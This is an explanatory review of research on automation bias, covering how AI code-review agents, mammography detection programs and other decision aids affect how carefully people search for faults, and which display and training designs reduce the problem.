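| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete list |
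|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number of provided issues kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

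GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. But the final reviews by developers who started from them listed a median of 50%, the same as those by developers working alone. The additional issues in their reviews were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including one that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

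Neither kind of help appeared to save time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Developers felt about equally confident in all three conditions. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the automated review had drawn developers' attention to the lines it mentioned and away from the rest. They recommend showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished.

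### Did the developers search less?

Developers seem to have added only 8 percentage points to what GPT-4 found, but this doesn't establish that they stopped searching. They would have ended at the same 50% if they had searched as usual and GPT-4 had listed only issues they would have found anyway.

The formula shows that the net effect depends heavily on this overlap. If developers found exactly half of the planted issues in both conditions and kept all of GPT-4's correct comments, as the table assumes, those who started from GPT-4's review found 14% of the issues it had missed.

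| Flagged issues that developers would find alone (assumed) | Unflagged issues found alone | Unflagged issues found with GPT-4's review | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 36 |
| 75% | 32% | 14% | 18 |
| 100% | 14% | 14% | 0 |

These assumptions imply a loss unless developers working alone would have found everything that GPT-4 listed. That is unlikely, even though people and programs often find the same faults easy to spot. The averages therefore suggest that developers who saw GPT-4's list found fewer of the issues that were not on it.

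However, the averages are imprecise. The 42% is a mean and the 50% is a median, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough answer. Developers in each condition also had only about 96 chances in total to find a planted issue. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding one, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from half to twice the odds. If developers working alone find 50% of the issues, those with GPT-4's review might find anywhere from 33% to 66%. At 66%, they would have found about 41% of the unflagged issues, and there might have been no loss.

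The smaller number of distinct lines is weaker evidence than it seems. On average, two developers reviewed each program in each condition. If both started from the same comments and kept most of them, they would comment on many of the same lines, however carefully they read the rest of the program. The number of lines each developer commented on did not differ significantly between conditions.

The number of issues that developers added themselves is another rough test of whether they kept searching. Those who started from the complete list added an average of 5.6 issues to the four planted ones. Developers working alone found about as many unplanted issues, roughly 5.7, since about two of the 7.7 issues they reported were planted. Developers who started from GPT-4's review added 4.7 issues. That is about what they would have added if they had searched as thoroughly as developers working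 alone and GPT-4 had already listed about three of the 7.7 issues that a developer finds alone, which is plausible. These figures count trivial issues as well as serious ones, but they don't suggest that developers simply edited the list and stopped.

A much better test would be to check which of the 48 issues each GPT-4 review mentioned, then compare how often developers found the ones it missed with and without that review. This should be possible without a new experiment, because Tufano and colleagues have published the list of issues, GPT-4's reviews and the study data. But there would be only about 56 chances per condition to find an issue GPT-4 missed, so a drop of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

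### More complete critiques with CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) reported a more encouraging result. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience critiqued such code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. One rating, comprehensiveness, measured whether a critique covered every clear and severe problem.

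People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

This does not necessarily conflict with Tufano's result. CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did, whereas GPT-4 listed slightly fewer planted issues than Tufano's developers found alone. CriticGPT could therefore raise the total number of bugs found even if people searched less for the ones it missed.

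The measures also differ. Tufano's group counted the planted issues that developers found, while OpenAI's raters judged whole critiques and tended to rate longer ones as more comprehensive. The contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone, so CriticGPT may have helped partly by giving them a longer list to start from. Tufano's developers also submitted longer reviews with more issues when they started from GPT-4's comments, so they might have scored better on OpenAI's scale than they did on planted issues.

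The tasks also differed. The comparison of people with and without CriticGPT used bugs that a contractor had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues say these bugs are more natural than planted ones but typically easier for people to spot.

OpenAI's study doesn't show whether people overlooked more of the bugs that CriticGPT missed. Contractors added comments less often than they kept or deleted CriticGPT's, but they may have had little to add. The published comparison doesn't separate the bugs that CriticGPT flagged from those it missed, so it leaves the question unanswered, as Tufano's study does.

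Seeing someone else's comments can also help people find bugs. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some after seeing existing review comments. The comments helped those reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. For example, a comment about one missing check might remind a reviewer to look for others.

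### What stronger review agents leave for people

GPT-4's reviews are now mainly of historical interest. Tufano's group pasted a whole program into a chat prompt, while current review agents can search a project's files and run its code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a real bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest afterwards.

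The five most important comments from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the planted issues in Tufano's experiment included style and documentation problems. The newest model in the test dated from July 2026, so later models may do better.

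The table uses the benchmark's published rates for three of the models to show what happens to the remaining bugs as agents improve. The last column gives the share of each model's misses that human reviewers had caught without its help.

| Model | Bugs flagged, out of 100 | Bugs left unflagged | Unflagged bugs that human reviewers had caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 67 | 43% |
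| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 52 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 | 28 | 36% |

The stronger models missed far fewer bugs, but the bugs they missed were only slightly harder for people to find. An ordinary human reviewer could have found more than a third of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed, so a reviewer who stopped looking would let through bugs they could have caught.

The remaining bugs become rarer. If one pull request in ten contains a bug, a reviewer would encounter an unflagged bug in about one in 19 pull requests with Claude Opus 4.6 and one in 36 with Claude Opus 5. A careful search would then find a bug about half as often. If reviewers respond to rarity as people do in visual search experiments, they may demand more evidence before they report a bug. Nobody seems to have tested this with code review agents.

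Agents were less likely to find a bug when the pull request was large or mixed several kinds of change. They did much better when the bug was visible in the changed lines than when finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs. This helps explain why their performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

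Across six large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. A reviewer may therefore often see a comment about something else in the same file as an unflagged bug. That comment might draw attention to the right file, or it might lead the reviewer to assume the agent has already dealt with the file's problems. In mammography, readers also missed more cancers when the program had marked only the wrong areas.

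Sometimes an agent approves the faulty code. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The same text could mislead a human reviewer, who would then get false confirmation from the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment where an AI reviewed a function with a planted error in its interpolation method. In all five runs, the AI raised a different concern and declared the implementation correct.

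Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together could catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure combines the bugs the agent found with those people caught on their own, so it assumes that people would act on every correct comment and search just as well as they did without the agent. If they acted on every correct comment but found nothing else, the total would be 71.9%, well above the 50% that people caught alone. Even if they found nothing themselves, they would have to ignore about three in ten of the agent's correct comments before the total fell to 50%.

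This calculation is only a guide, because the 50% comes from the way the researchers chose the bugs, and the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody found. The calculation also doesn't count the effort of dealing with false alarms. The best agent made about six comments per pull request, and a reviewer has to check each one.

### Faster reviews and worries about shallow ones

Records from real projects show how reviewers behave, but not how many bugs they miss. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, covering the periods before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. They sorted the projects into three groups by speed of adoption. After agents were introduced, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in one group and from 10.4 to 5.9 in another. It did not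 change significantly in the third, which had relied heavily on earlier language models.

Time per thousand lines also falls when pull requests get larger, and projects tended to use agents on larger ones. But the share of reviews that took more than two days fell as well, so some of the gain in speed is probably real. Yang and colleagues cite a less favourable result from a company study of 4,335 pull requests, in which the average time to close one increased after automated review began.

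Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they did not count bugs. They looked for warning signs in the review process, such as an empty description or a very large change. The main increase was in how often the same reviewer handled at least half of a developer's pull requests. Since an AI tool counted as a reviewer, a project that used one tool for all its reviews would show this sign automatically. The increase is therefore weak evidence about whether reviews became worse at catching bugs.

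In 75–95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents summarised the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. In one case, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A short reply could mean that the reviewer read little beyond the summary, though it may also follow a careful reading.

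*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that discussions in which people review human-written code lead to related changes more often than discussions involving AI agents. Agents' comments may be less useful, or developers may take them less seriously. The finding doesn't show what reviewers missed in either kind of discussion.

Developers see both benefits and risks in using AI for code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review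 was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Developers suggested remedies for most of the problems they reported, but none for relying too much on AI.

Reviews may also be shallow because AI writes much of the code, which leaves reviewers with more and larger pull requests. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% of respondents said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. A reviewer with too much to read may skim whether or not an automated review is available. Heavy workloads may also lead people to use automated review, so the two causes are hard to separate in a survey.

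Some of the change in attention is deliberate. In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent. This makes sense if the agent catches most low-level bugs, but reviewers who concentrate on design may be less likely to notice a wrong condition on a line the agent has passed. A company could measure this by hiding the agent's comments on a random sample of pull requests and later comparing how many bugs of the kind the agent missed got through in each group.

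### Learning to find faults in code

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a bug that the agent has missed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar code. Their experiment was about acquiring a skill, whereas the colonoscopy studies were mainly about whether experienced people lose one.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant. None of the developers had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs using Trio, and the assistant could supply complete, correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could understand Trio's concepts, work out what code did, and find and explain errors.

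Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The article gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference in scores was statistically significant. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which come closest to the skill a reviewer needs. Developers without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them themselves, so they had practised debugging. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's experiment, people who had steered by hand later detected changes better than people who had only watched. But the size of the debugging gap is uncertain, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types and the quiz had only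 14 questions.

How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix problems in their code averaged 24%, the lowest. This last use is the most like relying on an automated reviewer, but these four may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the groups are small and the article reports no formal test of where the effect was concentrated. Developers also chose how to use the assistant, so only the overall comparison between AI and no AI is randomised.

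The experiment has other limits as evidence about code review. The assistant mainly explained and wrote code, whereas a review agent comments on existing code, and a developer who has to check those comments might learn from them. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last for months or disappear with more experience of Trio. However, participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, and more than half of all participants had at least seven years' experience.

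Developers learn partly by reviewing code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of respondents agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed, and 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than before. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived, so the survey provides little evidence about how well newcomers learn to find bugs. A direct test would be to randomly assign new developers to review code with or without an agent for several months, then have them all review unfamiliar code with planted bugs, without an agent.

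## Changing when and how the aid shows its findings

Tufano's group advised hiding an automated code review until the human reviewer has finished. Designers can also show prompts only on request, raise or lower the alert threshold, or change the information the aid gives users.

### Prompts after a first search

A prompt that appears with an image draws the eye at once, and people may then neglect other areas. If they search the image before the prompt appears, it cannot affect that search. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* with 20 students briefly trained to spot cancers. In one session, any prompts appeared with the mammogram. In the other, students first answered whether the mammogram contained a cancer, then saw any prompts and could change their answer.

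Each session had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer that Kunar had pasted onto a normal mammogram. The simulated program marked the cancer on 60 of these 100 images, marked the wrong place on 20 and marked nothing on the other 20. It also put false prompts on a quarter of the normal images.

Students missed 29% of the cancers when prompts appeared immediately and 21% when they appeared later, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the prompt was in the wrong place. For cancers on images without a prompt, the difference was not statistically significant. Delaying prompts may therefore reduce distraction, but the experiment gives little evidence that it helps people find cancers when no prompt appears.

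Even the improvement with misplaced prompts is open to doubt, because students did not have to point to the cancer. Someone who trusted a misplaced prompt and answered "present" got credit for a cancer they had not seen. Students took an average of 1.25 seconds over the first answer and only half a second over the second, so they hardly searched again. Kunar suggests that they assumed the program had noticed something they had missed. But if they had believed every prompt, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal images with delayed prompts. They did not, so some of the improvement may be real.

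But the delay also led students to miss more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6% when prompts came immediately), perhaps because some people stuck to their first answer. By a rough calculation from these averages, delayed prompts would lead to more missed cancers overall if the program correctly marked more than about 75–85% of all cancers. The exact figure depends on how the published averages weight the different kinds of cancer.

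Searching first has another possible drawback, because people who expect a second check may search less. Suppose that spending ten more seconds on each image would let a reader find another 10 of every 100 cancers. If a program will later point out eight of those 10, the extra time adds only two. The reader may then reasonably decide to stop sooner, and nobody finds the two cancers that the program misses.

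Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) that found signs of this "safety net" effect. People covered less of the image in their first search when they knew prompts would follow than when they had no program at all. Kunar replies that her students did better when they searched first, but she compared delayed prompts with immediate ones, not with unaided reading. People who search before seeing prompts could still do worse than people working without the program. In the UK trial, readers had to look at the films before seeing the prompts, and they still marked fewer of the cancerous features that the program had missed.

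A rule can at least protect what people find in their first search. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports that ordinary practice strongly discouraged readers from downgrading a finding because of the program's output. If readers follow this rule, they will not drop a suspicion they have already recorded just because the program gave no prompt. But the rule does not prevent a shorter first search, and it gives up one benefit of the program, since readers in the UK trial recalled fewer healthy women when no prompt appeared.

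### Prompts on request

Showing prompts only on request could spare people distracting false alarms. In Kunar's other experiment, 20 students again answered before seeing any prompts, then chose whether to check with the program. They chose to check for only 34% of the images. They were not significantly more likely to check when the image contained a cancer (40%) than when it did not (35%), so they did not reliably ask for help where they needed it.

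| | Prompts shown automatically | Prompts on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

The extra misses were mainly cancers that the program had marked correctly. There was no significant difference for cancers it had not marked. Students thus avoided many false alarms but lost much of the program's benefit.

They may also have been less motivated than professionals. About 14% of all answers came within a fifth of a second, too quickly for a proper search, and Kunar excluded these from the analysis. In the second experiment she encouraged students to take their time, and these very fast answers became rare.

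*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that let readers click on a spot they were unsure about. If the program had marked that spot, the workstation outlined it in a colour that showed the level of suspicion the program had assigned. Marks elsewhere stayed hidden. The design was meant to help readers judge what they had already noticed, because they often look at a cancer and decide that it is harmless.

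Nine readers, four of them screening radiologists, read 120 cases with and without this help. Forty cases contained a cancerous mass that the original screening had missed but that was visible in retrospect. The researchers measured how many masses readers located while falsely recalling fewer than 10% of the normal cases.

| | Masses located without the program | Masses located with the program |
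|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% |

Reading time hardly changed, at about 85 seconds per case without the program and 86 seconds with it. The radiologists gained less than the others, and one of the four did worse with the program.

On average, readers never clicked on half of the program's 546 false marks, so these could not distract them. But they also didn't click on or report about five of its 41 correct marks. Ordinary prompts might have drawn their attention to these places, but the workstation could not help with anything a reader had overlooked.

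Showing prompts only where the reader clicks could also make false reassurance worse. A reader who clicks on a suspicious spot and sees nothing has in effect learned that the program did not mark it, which may be more persuasive than the absence of a prompt on an image. The program had missed seven of the 40 cancers, but the published results do not separate these from the 33 it had marked. Readers could therefore have become worse at finding the seven even though they improved overall.

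The two experiments do not conflict, because Kunar compared requests with automatic prompts, while the workstation study compared requests with unaided reading. Clicking on a spot also takes less effort than calling up the whole image again, and cancers were much more common in the workstation study. In a more direct comparison that Kunar cites, Hupse and colleagues (2013) found that queries helped readers more than automatic prompts did. But that study also used a high share of cancers and showed readers some mammograms more than once. Its readers, like Kunar's students, made limited use of the program when they had to ask for it.

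### Setting the threshold for each user

As with the prescribing alerts, the best threshold depends on how people respond to the aid. Gadala and colleagues argue that it may therefore differ between users, and even between tasks for the same user.

They illustrate this with a collision alarm for drivers. Novices often overlook danger, so they may need a more sensitive alarm than experts. But they may also brake suddenly at false alarms that experts would ignore, which is a reason to make their alarm less sensitive. Only testing can show which effect is larger. Rain could reverse the answer, because experts may need more warnings when they cannot see well, while sudden braking by novices becomes more dangerous on a slippery road.

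Gadala and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated spelling checker that highlighted suspected errors without suggesting corrections. Each of the 47 participants edited two easy passages and two difficult ones. In each pair, they used a sensitive setting for one passage and a less sensitive setting for the other. Every easy passage contained 13 misspellings. The sensitive setting highlighted all 13 and nine correct words, while the less sensitive setting highlighted seven misspellings and three correct words.

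Switching to the sensitive setting therefore adds six correct highlights and six false alarms. This helps if a highlight increases a user's chance of fixing a misspelling more than it increases their chance of spoiling a correct word. The table below applies these counts to two imaginary users, assuming they never change a correct word unless the checker highlights it.

| Easy passage with 13 misspellings (invented users) | Strong speller | Weak speller |
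|---|---|---|
| Chance of fixing a highlighted misspelling | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of fixing an unhighlighted misspelling | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of spoiling a highlighted correct word | 10% | 60% |
| Errors left with the sensitive setting | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Errors left with the less sensitive setting | 4.0 | 9.4 |

Highlighting raises both users' chance of fixing a misspelling by 40 percentage points. The strong speller rarely spoils a correct word, so they do better with the sensitive setting. The weak speller spoils most of the correct words that the checker highlights, so they do better with the less sensitive setting. If the weak speller spoiled only 20% of those words, the sensitive setting would be better for both.

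The example assumes that people respond to a highlight the same way at either setting. But the extra false alarms may lead them to ignore highlights, and they may search the unhighlighted words less carefully if the checker seldom misses anything.

In the real experiment, the more able editors left 30% fewer errors in the easy passages with the sensitive setting, while the less able editors did better with the less sensitive one. In the difficult passages, the less able editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made little difference to the more able editors. These effects largely cancelled out in the averages, which were 6.8 and 7.5 remaining errors for the easy passages and 11.6 and 12.0 for the difficult ones.

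Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better setting depended on ability alone, and only one was significant. Three of four tests supported the idea that it depended on ability and difficulty together. The experiment had no condition without the checker, so it does not show whether either setting made people worse at finding misspellings the checker did not highlight.

Letting users choose the settings may not work. The 35 participants who preferred one setting were no more likely than chance to prefer the one with which they had done better. Gadala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people moved a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. An organisation that wants to tailor the settings would therefore have to measure how its own staff perform on realistic tasks. This could be worthwhile in breast screening, where one commercial program offered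 nine combinations of settings and managers can measure readers' misses and false alarms. It would be harder to justify for an ordinary spelling checker.

### Warning users that the aid can be wrong

If people trust an aid too much, warning them about its failures might make them search more carefully, and it takes less work than redesigning the aid. Kunar and Derrick Watson tested this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. They ran three experiments with 40 students each, in which half read about the benefits of the prompts and half read about their dangers.

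In the first experiment, the warning said that using the prompts incorrectly was likely to make students miss a cancer. It made no significant difference to misses or false alarms. The second experiment, in which half of the images contained a cancer, used a much stronger warning, which said that the prompts were often wrong and told students to ignore them. Students who received this warning missed fewer cancers when a prompt was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a normal image had a prompt. They missed no more of the correctly marked cancers, so they evidently still used the prompts.

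When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment with cancers in only 10% of the images, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. The warning did not significantly improve detection on images without prompts in either experiment. Similarly, Skitka's training about errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors in the flight simulator.

The comparison may also exaggerate the strong warning's effect. The other students' instructions told them to use the prompts and described the prompts as accurate, which could have made these students less careful and caused some of the difference. The experiments also had no group that worked without a program, so they do not show whether the warning removed the harm or only reduced it.

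It would make little sense for a hospital to buy a program and then tell its staff to ignore it. It might be more useful to tell readers which kinds of cancer the program tends to miss, so that they know what to search for themselves. Kunar and Watson recommend training health professionals to recognise the situations in which a program can fail, but they did not test such training.

### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

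An aid can also leave out its conclusion and show only the material behind it. People then have to weigh the evidence themselves, which should make automation bias less likely. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compared several ways of doing this. Participants judged whether sentences written by an AI chatbot were accurate. For each sentence, a second AI system had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict.

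The researchers divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, and the others saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had been least confident. The assistant had judged only 60.5% of these correctly. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

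| What participants saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when its verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The full output helped most when the assistant was right, but it made people much worse when the assistant was wrong. Evidence alone helped less when the assistant was right, but it did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong, and it was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The evidence may have remained useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

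By these figures, showing the full output would be better than showing only evidence if the assistant were right about more than roughly three-quarters of the sentences. It was right about 87.7% of the study's whole set of 1,918 sentences, most of which it had judged with more confidence. But the assistant was more accurate than people on the sentences it was confident about, so there was less reason to ask a person to check them. The case for showing only evidence is strongest for the uncertain sentences, where human judgement is most useful.

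Warnings did not stop people from following wrong verdicts here either. Everyone who had help read beforehand that the assistant could make mistakes, and saw a reminder on the display that its information might be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct, but this did not reduce over-reliance on the full output.

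One group saw arguments for both verdicts. This did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong, but it did not help when it was right. The display had about twice as much text as the next longest one, so people may have ignored much of it.

In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered it below their unaided accuracy. A display that helps beginners may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

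Other ways of avoiding a single verdict have been less successful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. One display offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Another split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers. When the AI alone got a question wrong, the most common answer among three unaided people was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw the list. With the partly completed questions, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

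In one of their tasks, people had to spot unsafe plans made by AI agents. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the partly completed questions. But they became more accurate on safe plans, so they may have become less willing to call any plan unsafe, as some mammogram readers became less willing to recall women. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not show that the displays caused these changes. They recommend testing displays that show evidence or ask for a person's own judgement before giving advice.

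Even a moderate loss of this kind can remove much of the reason for having a person check the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

Showing evidence may also be hard with aids that mark faults. The DeepMind assistant supplied evidence about every sentence, whereas a spelling checker shows nothing about the words it leaves unmarked. When prescribing software gives no alert, it could still list the interactions it has checked and point out that the patient's record contains no allergy information. A doctor would then know what remained to be checked, though none of these experiments tested whether such a list would lead people to do the remaining checks.

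## Keeping operators practised and alert

Most of the display changes helped people deal with wrong prompts but did little to help them find faults the aid had missed. Operators can catch those faults only if they keep searching without a prompt. Employers can try to maintain that habit through training and working routines, whatever the aid's display looks like.

### Meeting an aid's failures in training

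Instructors can warn trainees that an aid sometimes fails, and can also let them see it fail. In the simulated process plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) told all 24 participants that the diagnostic aid could fail, and also gave some of them wrong diagnoses from it during training. The participants who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did.

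It is less certain that they made fewer commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that only five participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is too few to compare two groups. The later experiment by Manzey's team, which compared two groups of 44 students, is better evidence that exposure reduces these errors.

People who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses learned to doubt what it told them. However, they did not check the plant more often for missed faults while the aid reported none.

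Bahner and colleagues, with Monika Elepfandt in place of Hüper, ran the complementary experiment on 23 engineering students. All the students were again told that the aid could fail. During practice, it announced all ten faults to one group and only eight of the ten to the other. Students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after every 20-minute practice run, so anyone who overlooked a fault the aid had missed would find out.

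The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid failed to announce the tenth and the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted an omission error if a student did not acknowledge an unannounced fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Had also met two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
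| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Practising with an aid that sometimes missed faults therefore greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid failed in the test. The extra checking did not fade over the nine faults before that failure, a period of probably about an hour. But the practice was on the same day as the test, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for weeks or months.

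The groups no longer differed at the second miss because the students without failure training had improved. The second fault was probably not much easier than the first, since the other group did equally well on both. A single miss during the work seems to have taught the untrained students about as much as the training had taught the others. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little. No group worked without the aid, so it is unclear whether the training removed the harm or only reduced it.

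The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had opened an average of 60% of the readings needed to check earlier diagnoses. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of those readings, compared with 49% for students who followed it. Students who made an omission error were no more likely to make a commission error.

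Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each function an aid performs. A course for mammogram readers that showed only false prompts might teach them to dismiss prompts without improving their search of unmarked areas.

Parasuraman and Manzey were less hopeful in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The failure-training results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since nearly one in five of the students who had experienced misses still overlooked each unannounced fault. But experiencing misses helped much more than instructions did. Everyone in the experiment had received the warning, and most of those who had received only the warning overlooked the first miss.

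### Giving the task back for a while

If operators stop looking at an automated task because other work competes for their attention, doing it by hand for a while should draw their attention back. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the simulated flight in which people steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine gauges.

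Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been detecting too few of the automation's failures did so. A control group's gauges stayed automated throughout. After those ten minutes, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the control group.

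*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a progress report for the US Navy, gives figures for an experiment of this design with 18 non-pilots. All the groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected about 62% on average. In an earlier experiment, people monitoring the gauges by hand had detected just over 75% of faults, so the manual work recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss.

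The two ways of choosing who took over the gauges worked about equally well. This is unsurprising, because most people were probably well below the required detection rate, which the report gives as 57%, and so would have had the manual spell under either rule.

In the first ten minutes after the gauges became automated again, people who had done the manual spell detected about 60% of failures, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. The gap narrowed over the next half hour. These figures must be approximate, because a detection rate that fell from 60% could not average 62%.

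Eight experienced pilots showed the same problem to a lesser degree. They detected about 70% of faults by hand and 55% of the faults that the automation missed. A period of working manually improved the pilots' later detection too.

In a further experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice during two hours of work, and their detection stayed above its original level. The researchers suggested that taking over repeatedly might eliminate the problem indefinitely, but two hours of work is weak evidence for that.

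When a task is returned to people, they miss some faults that the automation would have caught. The table shows the estimated net effect of working by hand for ten minutes in every 50. The estimates assume that people detect 75% of faults when working by hand. While the automation is running, they are assumed to detect 35% of the faults it misses if they have no periods of manual work, and 62% if they do. The two levels of reliability come from the 1992 gauge experiment.

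| Estimated share of all faults detected | Automation catches 14 of 16 faults | Automation catches 9 of 16 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges always automated | 92% | 72% |
| Ten manual minutes in every 50 | 91% | 82% |

On these assumptions, returning the gauges helps overall only if the automation misses more than about one fault in seven. With better automation, the faults people miss during the manual spells outnumber the extra ones they catch afterwards.

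Practising without automated help need not let more errors through if the work can wait. A code review agent could run in the background and show its comments only after the reviewer has finished, so the team would still learn of bugs that only the agent had found. This would not work for an engine fault that needs a response within ten seconds.

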